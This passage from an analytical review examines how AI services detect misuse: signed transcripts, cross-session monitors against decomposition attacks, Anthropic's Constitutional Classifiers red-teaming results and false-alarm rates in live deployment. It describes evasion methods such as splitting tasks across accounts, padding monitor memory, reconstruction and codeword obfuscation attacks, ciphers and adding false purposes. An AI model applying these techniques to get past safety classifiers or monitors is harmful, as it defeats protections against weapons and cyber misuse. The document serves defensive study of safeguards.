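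Microsoft suggests two ways for companies to protect the transcript. A company can store the conversation on its own servers, as ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot do, and ignore any other version of the earlier turns. Or it can attach a cryptographic signature, a code that only the company can produce, and check it when the transcript comes back. The signature won't match if anyone has changed the text. Neither method works for a model that people run on their own computers, because they control everything it receives. Microsoft also recommends filters on the model's input and output. An output filter can stop a harmful answer even if the assistant has accepted a false history, as long as that history doesn't make the filter more lenient.

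Signatures would create some difficulties for honest customers. A developer might shorten a long conversation to save money, or add sample exchanges to show the model what kind of answer to give. In either case, the signature would no longer match. A service could accept such transcripts but give no history discount for the turns it can't verify.

A valid signature proves only that the conversation took place. Someone planning a poisoning could still spend an hour asking real questions about nursing, and the service would correctly confirm that every turn was authentic.

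## History kept across conversations and accounts

Even a transcript that the service can verify covers only one conversation. When the user starts another, a conversation-level classifier ignores anything suspicious in the old one. An attacker can also use a decomposition attack, dividing a harmful task among several conversations so that each looks harmless. To detect this, a service needs evidence from more than one conversation and has to work out which conversations belong together.

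### Splitting a task into harmless pieces

Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, measured how much an attacker gains by using separate conversations. They divided two tasks, making a phishing kit and making an incendiary weapon, into steps with innocent explanations. They gave the steps to nine models in a single message, over several turns of one conversation, or in a new conversation for each step. An attempt counted as a success if the results met at least half the items on a checklist. The average success rate was 18.7% with a single message, 26% with several turns and 37.4% with separate conversations. The models also refused less often when the steps were in separate conversations. However, splitting the task made little difference for two models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

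*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case from 2025 in which attackers used Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, against thirty victims around the world. Their software split the operation into small tasks that looked like defensive security work. Anthropic identified the misuse by combining evidence from separate sessions.

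Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries*, studied an attacker who has a weak model without safeguards on their own computer and access to a strong commercial model that refuses dangerous requests. The weak model breaks a dangerous question into several harmless-looking ones, then uses the strong model's answers to work out the answer to the original question. The strong model receives only the harmless-looking questions, but the service can examine all the queries from the attacker's account across conversations.

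To test this attack, the researchers needed questions that the weak model couldn't answer and the strong model would refuse. They started with WMDP, a multiple-choice test on subjects close to hazardous knowledge, and had GPT-4.1 rewrite its questions to be more dangerous and difficult. They kept a question only if several strong models without safeguards agreed on the answer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused it, and weaker models got it wrong in at least four out of five tries. This left 50 biology questions out of about 4,800 candidates.

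Decomposition raised the attacker's success rate on GPT-5 from 1.3% to 50.6%. The first figure is below chance because refusals count as wrong answers. A better comparison is the weak model alone, which got 28% to 33% right when it answered its own sub-questions. The attacker gains less from a strong model if their own model is already good. Qwen3-235B, a much larger open model, answered 73% of the questions correctly on its own and did no better with help from GPT-5.

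Llama Guard 3 8B, a guard model that judged each prompt separately, had trouble detecting the attack. It ranked a random sub-question from the dangerous questions above a random one from ordinary WMDP questions 60% of the time. The figure was 71% for jailbreak prompts, and guessing would give 50%. Training the model on a fifth of the test prompts raised its results to 76% for sub-questions and 89% for jailbreaks.

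### Detectors that remember earlier conversations

The simplest kind of memory is a window containing a user's latest prompts. An attacker can defeat it by sending enough harmless questions to push the suspicious ones out of the window. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues instead stored up to 30 of the most suspicious prompts from the user's whole history and had a language model judge them together. Harmless prompts with low suspicion scores can't displace the suspicious ones, however many the user sends.

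The memory improved the trained Llama Guard only slightly, from 76% to 79%, but improved the larger Llama 3 70B from 71% to 86%. It also worked well against padding. When only 1 in 1,000 of an attacker's prompts was harmful, a threshold that caught 90% of attackers gave a precision of 14%, compared with 0.3% when prompts were scored separately.

Even so, 81% to 87% of the users flagged at that threshold were innocent, depending on the amount of padding. The paper calls this figure the "false positive rate", a term that usually means the share of innocent users who were flagged. Attackers are probably much rarer on a real service than in this test, so an even larger share of flags there would be wrong.

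Isak and Dressman recorded what each user had obtained instead of which prompts looked suspicious. In their system, Magnet, experts first list the components that each kind of attack requires. A language model then reads the assistant's replies from each session and marks which components they contain. The user's record is

*V* = *v*₁ OR *v*₂ OR ... OR *v*ₙ,

where each *v* is a row of ones and zeros for one session, and *V* has a one wherever any session does. The system flags the user when *V* contains a large enough share of the components for any one attack.

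Harmless sessions can't remove a mark from this record, so padding doesn't help the attacker. False statements of purpose don't help either, because the language model reads only the assistant's replies. The researchers compared three detectors on 336 scenarios:

| What the detector judges | Attacks caught | Flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 44.6% | 96.2% |
| The 20 most suspicious messages | 72.0% | 94.5% |
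| The record of components | 75.0% | about 95% |

The two detectors with memory performed similarly here, but an attacker can overload a memory that stores suspicious messages by sending many more of them. When the researchers added 25 copies of the messages from one attack session, the detector that kept 20 messages caught 43% of attacks, while Magnet caught 66%.

If the language model occasionally marks a component by mistake, an honest user's permanent record will fill up over the years, just as false alarms build up over a long conversation. The harmless examples in this test were WildChat conversations and failed attacks, not accounts with years of ordinary use. Magnet also can't detect kinds of attack that the experts haven't listed.

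A service could instead have a language model read the user's entire history, but dilution makes this less effective. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) tested one detector that judged each session separately and another that read every incoming message in order. Both became about half as good at catching attacks when the attacks were visible only across sessions. The full history fit well within the model's length limit, so cut text did not cause the loss. A detector that read only the 50 highest-ranked fragments continued to work. This evidence is preliminary, because each part of the test had 54 scenarios and the models came from only one company, but it agrees with the experiments on harmless filler.

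### Finding connections between accounts

None of these memories carry over to an attacker's new account unless the service can link it to the old one. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues tried to find that link in the requests themselves. Their monitor groups requests with similar meanings, even if they come from different accounts. When a group contains enough suspicious requests, a language model checks whether the most suspicious ones belong to one attack.

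The researchers tested the monitor on hacking exercises that one model had split into ordinary-looking engineering tasks for another model. With ten harmless conversations for every harmful one, the monitor caught 81% to 87% of the attacks and wrongly refused a request in 2.4% to 3.1% of harmless conversations. A monitor without memory caught 75% at a false positive rate of 2.7%. With 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, the monitor with memory caught 66% and the one without caught 55%, both at a false positive rate of 1.5%. Memory helped, but these false positive rates are high for ordinary traffic.

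Six people then spent two months trying to evade the monitor. They found that changing file names and vocabulary could split one attack across several groups. Ambiguous requests also stayed in the memory too long and caused false alarms. In response, the researchers made the monitor check several related groups and remove duplicate requests. The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers reused variations of the same prompt on different accounts.

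Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) reported far fewer false alarms in *TwinGate*, using a system that needs no identity information. They trained it to recognise pieces of the same harmful task even when their subjects differ. It caught more than 76% of split attacks and flagged fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests. Those harmless requests came from general collections of instructions and chats, so the test doesn't show how often the system would flag honest users who ask for the same things as attackers.

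### When the service can't tell who is asking

Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested that harder case in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, a later paper with the same lead author. They built 91 programming tasks that models refuse when asked directly, split them into 365 pieces, and produced 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces. These look-alikes are difficult to classify because code for a login page, for example, could be part of a phishing site or an ordinary shop. They judged a defence usable only if it blocked at most 1% of look-alikes and at most 0.5% of unrelated harmless requests.

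The table shows the results when the attacker made one attempt at each piece. The exact ledgers had perfect information about which piece each request would provide, which a real service wouldn't have.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Look-alikes blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the current request | 94.6% | 1.3% |
| Guard model on the current request | 100% | 0% |
| TwinGate | 100% | 0% |
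| Clusters of similar requests | 100% | 0% |
| Cumulative summary of related requests | 97.6% | 0.6% |
| Earlier requests and descriptions of known attacks | 94.4% | 1.4% |
| Ledger kept by a language model | 100% | 0% |
| Ledger based on similarity to known pieces | 93.9% | 1.4% |
| Exact ledger shared by all accounts | 0% | 22% |
| Exact ledger for each account, attacker using new accounts | 100% | 0% |

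The cumulative summary was the best defence within both limits, but 97.6% of attacks still succeeded against it. Some of these methods might do better in practice, because the language models that judged clusters, summaries and ledgers had only two billion parameters. They also received at most the first 400 characters of each request, and nearly all the look-alikes had an introduction that filled this space before the request itself began.

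A better model wouldn't solve the problem with the exact ledgers, though. Suppose one account asks for a login page, another for code to send emails and a third for advice on web hosting. The accounts could belong to one phisher or to three small businesses. If the requests and account details are identical in both cases, any defence that relies on them must treat both cases the same way. Even if it identifies every component of a phishing kit, it can't determine whether anyone will put them together. A separate ledger for each account would miss the phisher, while a shared ledger would treat the three businesses as one attacker.

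Sun, Zhao and colleagues also calculated the best result that any such defence could achieve when attack requests and look-alikes are indistinguishable. If the attacker makes one attempt, the lowest possible success rate is

max(0, 1 − *B*/*D*).

*B* is the average number of look-alikes the service is willing to block, and *D* is the number it would have to block to stop every attack. The service can stop a task by blocking any one of its pieces, so it should choose the piece that the fewest honest users request. If 20 honest users request that piece, the service must block all 20 to be sure of stopping the attack. If it is willing to block only five on average, it can stop the attack a quarter of the time. In the researchers' data, stopping every attack would mean blocking at least 17.5% of the look-alikes.

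If 1% of harmless traffic resembled part of an attack, blocking 22% of that traffic would add only about 0.2 percentage points to the overall false positive rate. But the errors would repeatedly affect the developers whose ordinary work produces that traffic.

Account history can improve on this limit if honest users keep their accounts and attackers open new ones. In the researchers' most favourable setup, a rule that treated new accounts as higher risk stopped every attack while blocking only 0.8% of look-alikes. When honest users also had new accounts, stopping every attack meant blocking 17.5% of look-alikes.

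Even in the favourable case, with at most 1% of look-alike requests blocked, retries raised the calculated success rate of attacks from zero to 37% with two attempts and 92% with sixteen. Part of this rise comes from how the researchers counted errors, since honest users who are blocked also retry, which adds to the number of blocked requests. If the service counted each blocked task once, retries would not change the theoretical limit. The actual defences were more vulnerable to retries. In one favourable test, the wording classifier let through 9% of attacks on the first attempt and the similarity-based ledger let through none, but about 99% succeeded against each after a single retry.

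### What a good record is worth

A clean new account deserves almost no history discount, because an attacker can create such an account just by signing up. Attackers also abandon accounts that have drawn suspicion, and services ban others, so the accounts attackers still use tend to have clean records.

New accounts can be cheap and plentiful. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes three AI companies that used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, an average of nearly 700 per account. The companies wanted to train their own models on Claude's answers, but someone planning a decomposition attack could spread requests over many accounts in the same way. Dekker's *How fraudulent AWS accounts feed a Claude distillation market* (2026) reports finding a seller who offered access to Claude at six cents on the dollar,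 and examines software that automatically creates free accounts and pools them.

An older account with a good record is better evidence of legitimate use if such accounts cost more to obtain. Suppose a service treats an account with less suspicion only after six months of paid use at $20 a month, and bans it after a failed attack. If one attack in ten succeeds, an attacker will need ten accounts on average, costing $1,200. That might deter someone acting on impulse, but not a well-funded group, which could prepare all ten accounts at once. The attacker could also buy or steal an established account, so the relevant cost is that of the cheapest route. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues note that switching accounts can require new payment methods and identity checks, and may create patterns that a service can detect. Programmes for verified users are meant to raise this cost further.

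A good record can also belong to someone other than the person now asking, as when someone steals an account. According to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* (2026), Anthropic says that Chinese AI companies sent their own customers' prompts to Claude through thousands of fraudulent accounts. Such an account's history mixes many people's requests, so a thousand harmless questions from some of them are weak evidence of what the next person intends. The same is true when an honest company serves all its customers through one account.

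Stronger links between accounts would make records more informative but reduce users' privacy. Isak and Dressman suggest looking for shared payment methods, devices or internet addresses. This would require a service to keep more information about all its users to find a few attackers, and it could wrongly link people who share a computer or network. Sun, Zhao and colleagues mention privacy-preserving credentials as a possible alternative, but note that stronger identity checks can also make a service harder to access.

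The form of the record also affects privacy. A memory of a user's most suspicious prompts may preserve the questions about drugs, violence or illness that the user would least want anyone to read. A row of ones and zeros reveals less, but makes it harder for a reviewer to tell whether a mark was a mistake. If users can delete their conversations, the service also has to decide how to treat accounts with little history. Declining to lower these users' suspicion scores leaves them where they started, but raising the scores would penalise people for protecting their privacy.

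## Human red-teaming of classifiers that read the whole exchange

Red-teaming means having people attack a system so its developer can find its weaknesses before real attackers do. It is a harder test than replaying old conversations, because people change their approach when a classifier blocks them. Anthropic has paid red-teamers to attack several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, which are meant to stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The 2025 version judged requests and replies separately, while its successors judge them together. Red-teamers found fewer serious weaknesses per attempt in the successors, which also refused fewer requests from ordinary users.

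### Separate classifiers for requests and replies

The "constitution" is a list of plain-language rules about what the classifiers should block and allow. For example, the rules might allow explanations of school chemistry but forbid instructions for purifying restricted chemicals. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, had a language model write both allowed and forbidden requests and replies. They then varied these texts by translating them, rewording them and adding known jailbreak techniques, and trained two classifiers on the results. The input classifier checked the user's request. The output classifier checked Claude's reply without the request, updating its score with every token so that it could cut off a harmful reply partway through.

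The researchers were mainly worried about universal jailbreaks, attack strategies that work on most harmful questions in a field. Someone without scientific training would need reliable answers to many questions to build a weapon, so a trick that works only once is much less useful. To find universal jailbreaks, they invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. A language model graded each answer by checking it for details that an unguarded model usually gave. An answer passed if it scored at least half the unguarded model's average.

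About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours. They tried gradual escalation, role-play, ciphers and splitting a task into harmless-looking pieces, but nobody got passing answers to all ten questions with one strategy. One participant seemed to have succeeded, but the researchers then found a programming error that let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged a reply. The prototype was far too strict for real use because it would have refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic.

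In February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a version that covered only chemical weapons. Four participants got answers to all eight questions, and Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak. According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), each of the four needed at least 33 hours. Successful methods included using ciphers and replacing the names of dangerous chemicals with harmless words.

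### Attacks that exploit the separation

Cunningham and colleagues found that two broad kinds of attack could get past separate input and output classifiers. One, the reconstruction attack, scatters pieces of a harmful request through harmless text, such as a large computer program, and asks the model to reassemble the request and answer it. The input classifier therefore receives mostly harmless text. This is a form of benign padding, but the padding hides the request instead of making the user seem trustworthy.

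An output obfuscation attack makes the model disguise its answer. A classifier can recognise some disguises, such as a standard encoding, from the reply alone, but others make sense only with the request. For example, if the user has told the model to call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings", the reply may read like a recipe, and the output classifier does not receive the message that explains the code. The riddle about hydrochloric acid works the same way.

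These disguises can also make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tried two such disguises on difficult science questions. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% correctly without a disguise, 49% with one disguise and 32.3% with the other. The gap between the two suggests that attackers could find disguises that harm the answers less.

To close these gaps, the researchers replaced the two classifiers with a single exchange classifier. It checks the reply in batches of tokens alongside the request, so it can connect a coded reply with the message that defined the code. Reconstruction attacks also become easier to detect, because the model often reassembles the scattered pieces in its reply. The change required no special training. The researchers gave an input classifier the replies as well as the requests.

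Context serves here to explain what a reply means, and it often makes a harmless-looking reply more suspicious.

### Adding a cascade and a probe

The exchange classifier used about 50% more compute than the separate classifiers because a larger language model had to check every reply. Cunningham and colleagues reduced the compute with a two-stage cascade. A model about a third the size of the main classifier screened every exchange and passed roughly 10% of the traffic to the main classifier, which was the only one that could refuse a request.

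Users don't notice when the first stage wrongly flags their messages, as long as the second stage clears them. The first stage can therefore have a low threshold and a high false positive rate. But an attack that the first stage misses never reaches the second, so the researchers set the threshold to flag the vast majority of attacks from earlier red-teaming.

In the final system, a linear probe replaced the small model. For each token, the probe multiplies Claude's internal activations from every layer by learned weights and adds up the results. The researchers estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier.

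When the probe's score passes a threshold, a version of Claude Haiku 4.5 trained as a classifier also scores the exchange. The system then combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

Both scores are log-odds, so zero means a 50% probability that the exchange is harmful, and a negative score means it is probably harmless. If the probe gives a score of 2, or about 88%, and the classifier gives −3, or about 5%, the final score is −0.25, or about 44%. The classifier lowers the score considerably, but the probe still affects the result.

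Combining the scores helps because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. In a test on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, the two together let through fewer attacks than either did alone, and fewer than a pair of language-model classifiers. The researchers chose the best weights for each pair using the same exchanges, which makes the results look slightly better than they should. The effect is probably small, though, because equal weights worked nearly as well for the probe and the Haiku classifier.

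The trial mentioned earlier tested this system on Claude Sonnet 4.5's live traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. It was a shadow deployment, in which a system normally scores requests without affecting the answers users receive. The second stage cleared about 109 of every 110 exchanges that the probe passed on.

### How the probe treats a harmless opening

The probe has to score each token as it arrives, but each exchange in its training data has only one label for the whole text. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same chemistry lesson, and only one goes on to discuss a weapon. Ordinary training would penalise the probe for scoring the lesson as harmless in the exchange that discusses a weapon and for scoring it as harmful in the other. The best compromise would be a score of 50% throughout the lesson, even though the lesson is harmless. People who only wanted to learn chemistry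 would then be much closer to setting off a false alarm.

Cunningham and colleagues avoided this with a softmax-weighted loss. The loss is the penalty that training tries to reduce, and this version gives most of the weight to the tokens with the highest scores:

weight of a token = exp(*z*/*τ*) / sum of exp(*z*/*τ*) over all tokens.

Here *z* is the score at that token and *τ*, which the researchers set to 1, controls how strongly the weight concentrates on high scores. If each token in the lesson scores −4 and each token about the weapon scores 3, a weapon token gets *e*⁷, or about 1,100 times, as much weight as a lesson token. The probe can therefore score the lesson as harmless with almost no penalty, even when the whole exchange is labeled harmful.

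The same weighting discourages false alarms. If the classifier wrongly gives one token in a harmless exchange a score of 3 and the rest −4, that token accounts for most of the penalty unless the exchange is very long.

The weights apply only during training. In use, the system doesn't average the lesson's low scores with the scores for the rest of the conversation, so a long lesson can't dilute a dangerous passage as it would under the mean rule.

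The system smooths the scores over neighbouring tokens. During training, the researchers averaged them over 16 tokens, or roughly a dozen words, so that one odd token wouldn't look like an attack. In use, they replaced this with a decaying average. They don't give its rate of decay, but if each new token contributes one-eighth of the average, and a harmless opening scoring −4 is followed by harmful text scoring 3, the average rises above zero after seven tokens, however long the opening was. At that rate, an attacker would gain only a few words from the smoothing.

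Suspicious text fades from the average just as quickly. If ten slightly worrying passages were spread through a conversation, each would raise the score briefly, but the increases wouldn't accumulate. Smoothing therefore reduces false alarms from isolated tokens but can't detect gradual escalation. To detect escalation, the system depends on the second-stage classifier and on Claude's internal numbers, which reflect the earlier text as well as the current token.

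The training method doesn't rule out the possibility that harmless text still influences the score through those same internal numbers. The researchers tested their probes only on texts of up to 20,000 tokens, and in the Google DeepMind experiments described above, some probes missed attacks buried in much longer inputs.

### Results for the four systems

Red-teamers attacked four versions of the system, trying to get answers to eight forbidden questions. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it produced passing answers to at least six of the questions. The table gives compute as a percentage of what the separate classifiers needed.

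| System | Model protected | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Live traffic refused | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
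| Cascade with probe | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

Replacing separate classifiers with an exchange classifier roughly halved both the rate of vulnerabilities and the share of live traffic refused. Changing the threshold alone would normally improve one and worsen the other. The researchers had also set both systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, so the exchange classifier wasn't simply stricter.

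Complete successes also became rarer. Four of the 13 attacks on the separate classifiers produced passing answers to all eight questions, taking an average of 27 hours to develop by the red-teamers' own estimates. Only one attack on the exchange classifier did so, and it took 100 hours. The final system refused more traffic than the two before it, but its single high-risk vulnerability produced passing answers to fewer than eight questions.

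### Why the 2025 refusal rate looks so much higher

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. In the table, the drop appears much smaller, from 0.073% to 0.050%, or about a third. The drops differ because the two starting figures come from different systems and different measurements.

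Sharma and colleagues obtained the 0.38% by running a chemical weapons classifier on 5,000 Claude.ai conversations. This figure is the increase in refusals compared with Claude alone, or about 19 extra conversations, and Anthropic reported that it was not statistically significant. A version they trained for all four types of weapon had a false positive rate of about 1.74% on live traffic.

The 0.073% figure comes from a later version of the separate classifiers, with new thresholds, during its first week on live traffic. It is also a share of queries, and a conversation can contain several. If conversations averaged five queries and refusals were independent, refusing 0.073% of queries would affect about 0.36% of conversations. The actual share depends on how long the conversations were and how the refusals clustered, but the difference in units alone could explain most of the gap.

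All four rates in the table are flag rates, so they include any correct refusals. Anthropic describes the 0.05% as a refusal rate "on harmless queries", but Cunningham and colleagues define it as the share of all queries that were refused.

### How strong the evidence is

The number of vulnerabilities is so small that if the separate classifiers and the exchange classifier were equally easy to break, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the exchange classifier about a quarter of the time. The three later systems together had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, and chance would produce a result that good less than 5% of the time. Even this figure overstates the certainty, because it treats the attempts as independent, and one person may have sent thousands of variations on the same idea.

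Context may not explain the whole improvement. The older system's output classifier was a small model, while the exchange classifier checked replies with Claude Haiku 3.5, a larger model that might have caught more attacks even without seeing the request. To isolate the effect of context, the researchers would have needed to test the same model with and without the request.

The systems also protected different Claude models. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to matter little for security, because the classifiers provide most of the protection. Sharma and colleagues had tested that claim on a sample of prompts from their red-teamers. About 16% of the attacks succeeded on a model without safety training, and 14% on one with it. Adding the input classifier reduced the success rate to 2%, and adding both classifiers reduced it to 0.5%. But the models may have attracted different users, which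 could affect how often the classifiers refused live traffic.

The bounty's terms also changed. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* announced rewards of up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of classifiers protecting Claude 3.7 Sonnet. For the last two systems, the top reward rose to $35,000, with a bonus for more detailed answers. The researchers also replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants the old ones for practice, along with the grading criteria. Better pay and more guidance should have helped the attackers, so the table may understate the improvement. The new questions could have shifted the results either way.

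A bounty programme also misses attackers who don't take part. No participant found an attack that got past the two-stage cascade and made the model answer every question in as much detail as an unguarded one. But experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks, with substantial effort and automated tools. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that finding no problems doesn't show that the risk is low, particularly when red-teamers have limited access or resources. The final system had the fewest attempts of the four, so finding only one vulnerability in it calls for the same caution.

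The counts also leave out narrower successes, because an attack that produced one dangerous answer, or even five, would not count as a high-risk vulnerability. That standard fits Anthropic's main concern, a person who needs help with dozens of questions over weeks or months. Anthropic acknowledges that its protection is weaker when a little guidance is enough, as it might be for the poisoner in the ricin example.

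None of the red-teaming programmes tested a history discount. The researchers didn't give the classifier the same harmful request with and without a harmless opening, and they didn't tell participants that such an opening would lower the score. Participants could still write one, and some in the 2025 programme escalated gradually. If harmless openings had been an easy way past the exchange classifier, we might expect someone to have found it. But the published results don't show how many people tried, or whether any of the successful attacks worked that way. The results support giving a classifier the request so that it can interpret the reply, but they don't support lowering a score because the user's earlier questions were harmless.

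If someone had found such a weakness, Anthropic could have retrained the classifier on variations of the attack. Anthropic reports that in one test of this approach, training on variations of earlier attacks reduced the success rate of later ones from 11% to 0.53%. It also raised the false positive rate on difficult biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%. Even if the exchange classifier reduces false alarms at first, repeated retraining could bring some back, especially for people who work in the affected fields.

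Later outside tests have had mixed results. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes an automated attack that produced universal jailbreaks of Constitutional Classifiers, and recommends looking for suspicious patterns across many interactions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 reports that its newer classifiers for cyberattacks resisted most outside testing, although UK AISI got some harmful answers past them within hours. Anthropic strengthened the classifiers later that month after another bypass, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding.

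## What live services show

The most detailed public record of strict misuse classifiers on ordinary traffic comes from Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic launched in June 2026. Conversation history has caused false alarms there, and the largest reported reduction in them came from changing the classifier's rules rather than giving it more history. Services also use history after the model has replied, to look for misuse that no single request reveals.

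### Blocking during the conversation

Anthropic tuned Fable 5's classifiers to be cautious so that it could release the model sooner. The classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. In a later post, Anthropic said it had set a wider "safety margin" than for earlier models, so the classifiers block more harmless and low-risk requests that resemble dangerous ones. Many of the false alarms therefore resulted from Anthropic's policy, not from misread requests. They were also spread unevenly across uses, which the average doesn't show. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* warns people who use the model for cybersecurity to expect high rates of fallback to another model.

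According to the same page, the classifiers check everything the model reads, including memory, uploaded files, search results and material from connected applications. They may therefore block a request because of text the user didn't write. For example, a developer who asks for help with a spelling mistake might trigger them if the same project contains code for testing a security hole.

A flagged request can also cause further alarms while it stays in the conversation. After a fallback, the conversation continues on the weaker Opus model until the user switches back. The classifiers then check the old request again along with the new one, and may trigger a second fallback. Anthropic advises users to edit the earlier message before retrying.

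One mistake can therefore affect much of a session. Suppose 1,000 sessions have 40 messages each, and 50 of the sessions have a single false alarm at a random point. The classifier has flagged 50 of 40,000 messages, or about 0.1%. But if those users stay on Opus afterwards, Opus will answer about 1,000 messages, or 2.5%. If they instead switch back every time and the old request triggers the classifier every time, the 50 false alarms become about 1,000. The share of sessions with a fallback is 5% in all these cases, so a per-session rate doesn't show how much of each session was affected.

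A flagged request needs to stay in the classifier's input. Otherwise, an attacker could follow it with "go on", and the classifier's input wouldn't show what that referred to. Editing the message avoids this problem because it removes the original request from the model's context too. But it also lets attackers try one wording after another without leaving failed attempts in the conversation. In an internal test at Anthropic, an automated attacker had 400 turns to get help with a short hacking task, and it rewound or restarted the conversation whenever the classifiers blocked it. Fable 5 resisted this attacker better than Anthropic's earlier public models, although most of the tasks were simple.

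To notice such an attacker, a service has to keep a record of attempts that no longer appear in the conversation. When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention of all traffic on its most capable models, including traffic from business customers. Its stated safety reasons were to detect attacks that extend over many requests and to find and reduce false positives. If an attacker waited more than a month between steps, the service would have fewer earlier requests to connect to the new ones.

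Anthropic also makes repeated attempts cost money. If its biology classifiers block a request before the model has written anything, the user still pays for the input. At the launch price, a blocked request of 2,000 tokens would cost two cents, and 100,000 of them would cost $2,000. Anthropic doesn't charge for cybersecurity requests blocked at the same stage because, it says, it charges only in the categories with the lowest false positive rates. Cybersecurity therefore had a higher false positive rate than biology as of September 2026, though Anthropic gives neither figure.

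### Reports from users

Developers have complained about false alarms in coding tools, but it is unclear from most complaints whether conversation history was the cause. In *We are unable to complete this request because it was blocked*, a thread on the forum for the coding tool Cursor, a user reported that Anthropic's safety system had stopped a request. Someone replied that another developer had apparently triggered the system by using words like "explode" and "destroy" while building a game. The thread predates Fable 5, and those words could have been in the latest message or in earlier code.

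*Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash* (2026) reproduces a June complaint about the fallback itself. The user had to stop the Opus answer, return to the model menu, choose Fable again and retry. Anthropic has confirmed the two main parts of such complaints. It acknowledges on its help page that an old request can cause repeated fallbacks, and it acknowledged more false alarms in routine coding when it announced Fable 5's redeployment in July. Neither source shows how many of the coding alarms came from old text, so the frequency of repeated blocking is unknown.

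Context can also look suspicious because of its form. In advice on the filters for Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier model, Anthropic warned developers that long system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives the model) may resemble attempts to hide something if they contain complicated conditional rules. Anthropic also suggested that blocked users rephrase the question or add context about their legitimate purpose.

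Skill Struck's *FAQ* gives teachers similar advice, saying that adding an educational reason to a request will "likely let it through". The company runs a chat service for schools and sends each student's message through OpenAI's moderation service before it reaches Claude. The moderation service flags harmless messages about horror stories and monsters that get through when sent directly to Claude. Skill Struck attributes this to Anthropic's use of context, but different rules or thresholds might equally explain it, and the company gives no counts.

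If these additions do work, the classifiers are already less likely to flag a request because of its conversation history, whether or not anyone designed them to be. Attackers can also read the help pages and add a false purpose.

### Fewer false alarms without more history

In August 2026, Anthropic reduced the number of biology requests that Fable 5 passed to a weaker model by about 85%. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains how. At launch, the classifier had blocked almost everything related to biology. Anthropic rewrote the rules in its constitution and described the harmless uses in detail. Experts inside and outside the company commented on the changes. Anthropic then produced new training data from the revised rules, retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally triggered on harmful and dual-use research requests. (Dual-use requests are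 those that could serve either a beneficial or a harmful purpose.)

Users should now see far fewer fallbacks when they ask about lab results, symptoms or school biology, but toxicology remains a restricted research subject. The nursing student's question about ricin concerns both symptoms and a poison, so the classifier's rules have to specify which matters more.

The update didn't make the classifier more lenient towards users with harmless conversations behind them, so an attacker gains nothing from writing one. Attackers benefit only if the new rules allow something they need. This makes the update a useful comparison for the replay tests, in which reading the history cut Qiu and Li's false alarms by 57%, but the starting points were very different. It's much easier to remove 85% of the alarms from a classifier that blocks nearly all of biology than from one that already distinguishes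 homework from weapons research.

Anthropic's announcement gives no corresponding figure for missed misuse. Its diagram shows the boundary between allowed and blocked requests moving closer to the dangerous ones, and Anthropic also says the classifier now better distinguishes harmless requests from dual-use ones. Better discrimination would reduce false alarms without weakening security, while moving the boundary could let more misuse through. The 85% figure combines both effects, and the check that the classifier still "generally" triggers doesn't show how much each contributed.

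Account history may play a larger part in Anthropic's other models. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the company is trying to block fewer legitimate requests by improving the classifiers and by "factoring in a range of account trust signals". The page doesn't name the signals. Signals that are hard to fake, such as a verified employer, could be good evidence of honesty. But if a long run of harmless questions counts as a signal, a patient attacker could use one to earn looser checks for the whole account.

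### Asking the model to assess its own conversation

A check that runs after the reply can use the whole exchange, and its false alarms don't interrupt anyone. Reviewers still have to spend time on those false alarms, and may see a private conversation as a result. The check also runs too late to stop the user from receiving the answer.

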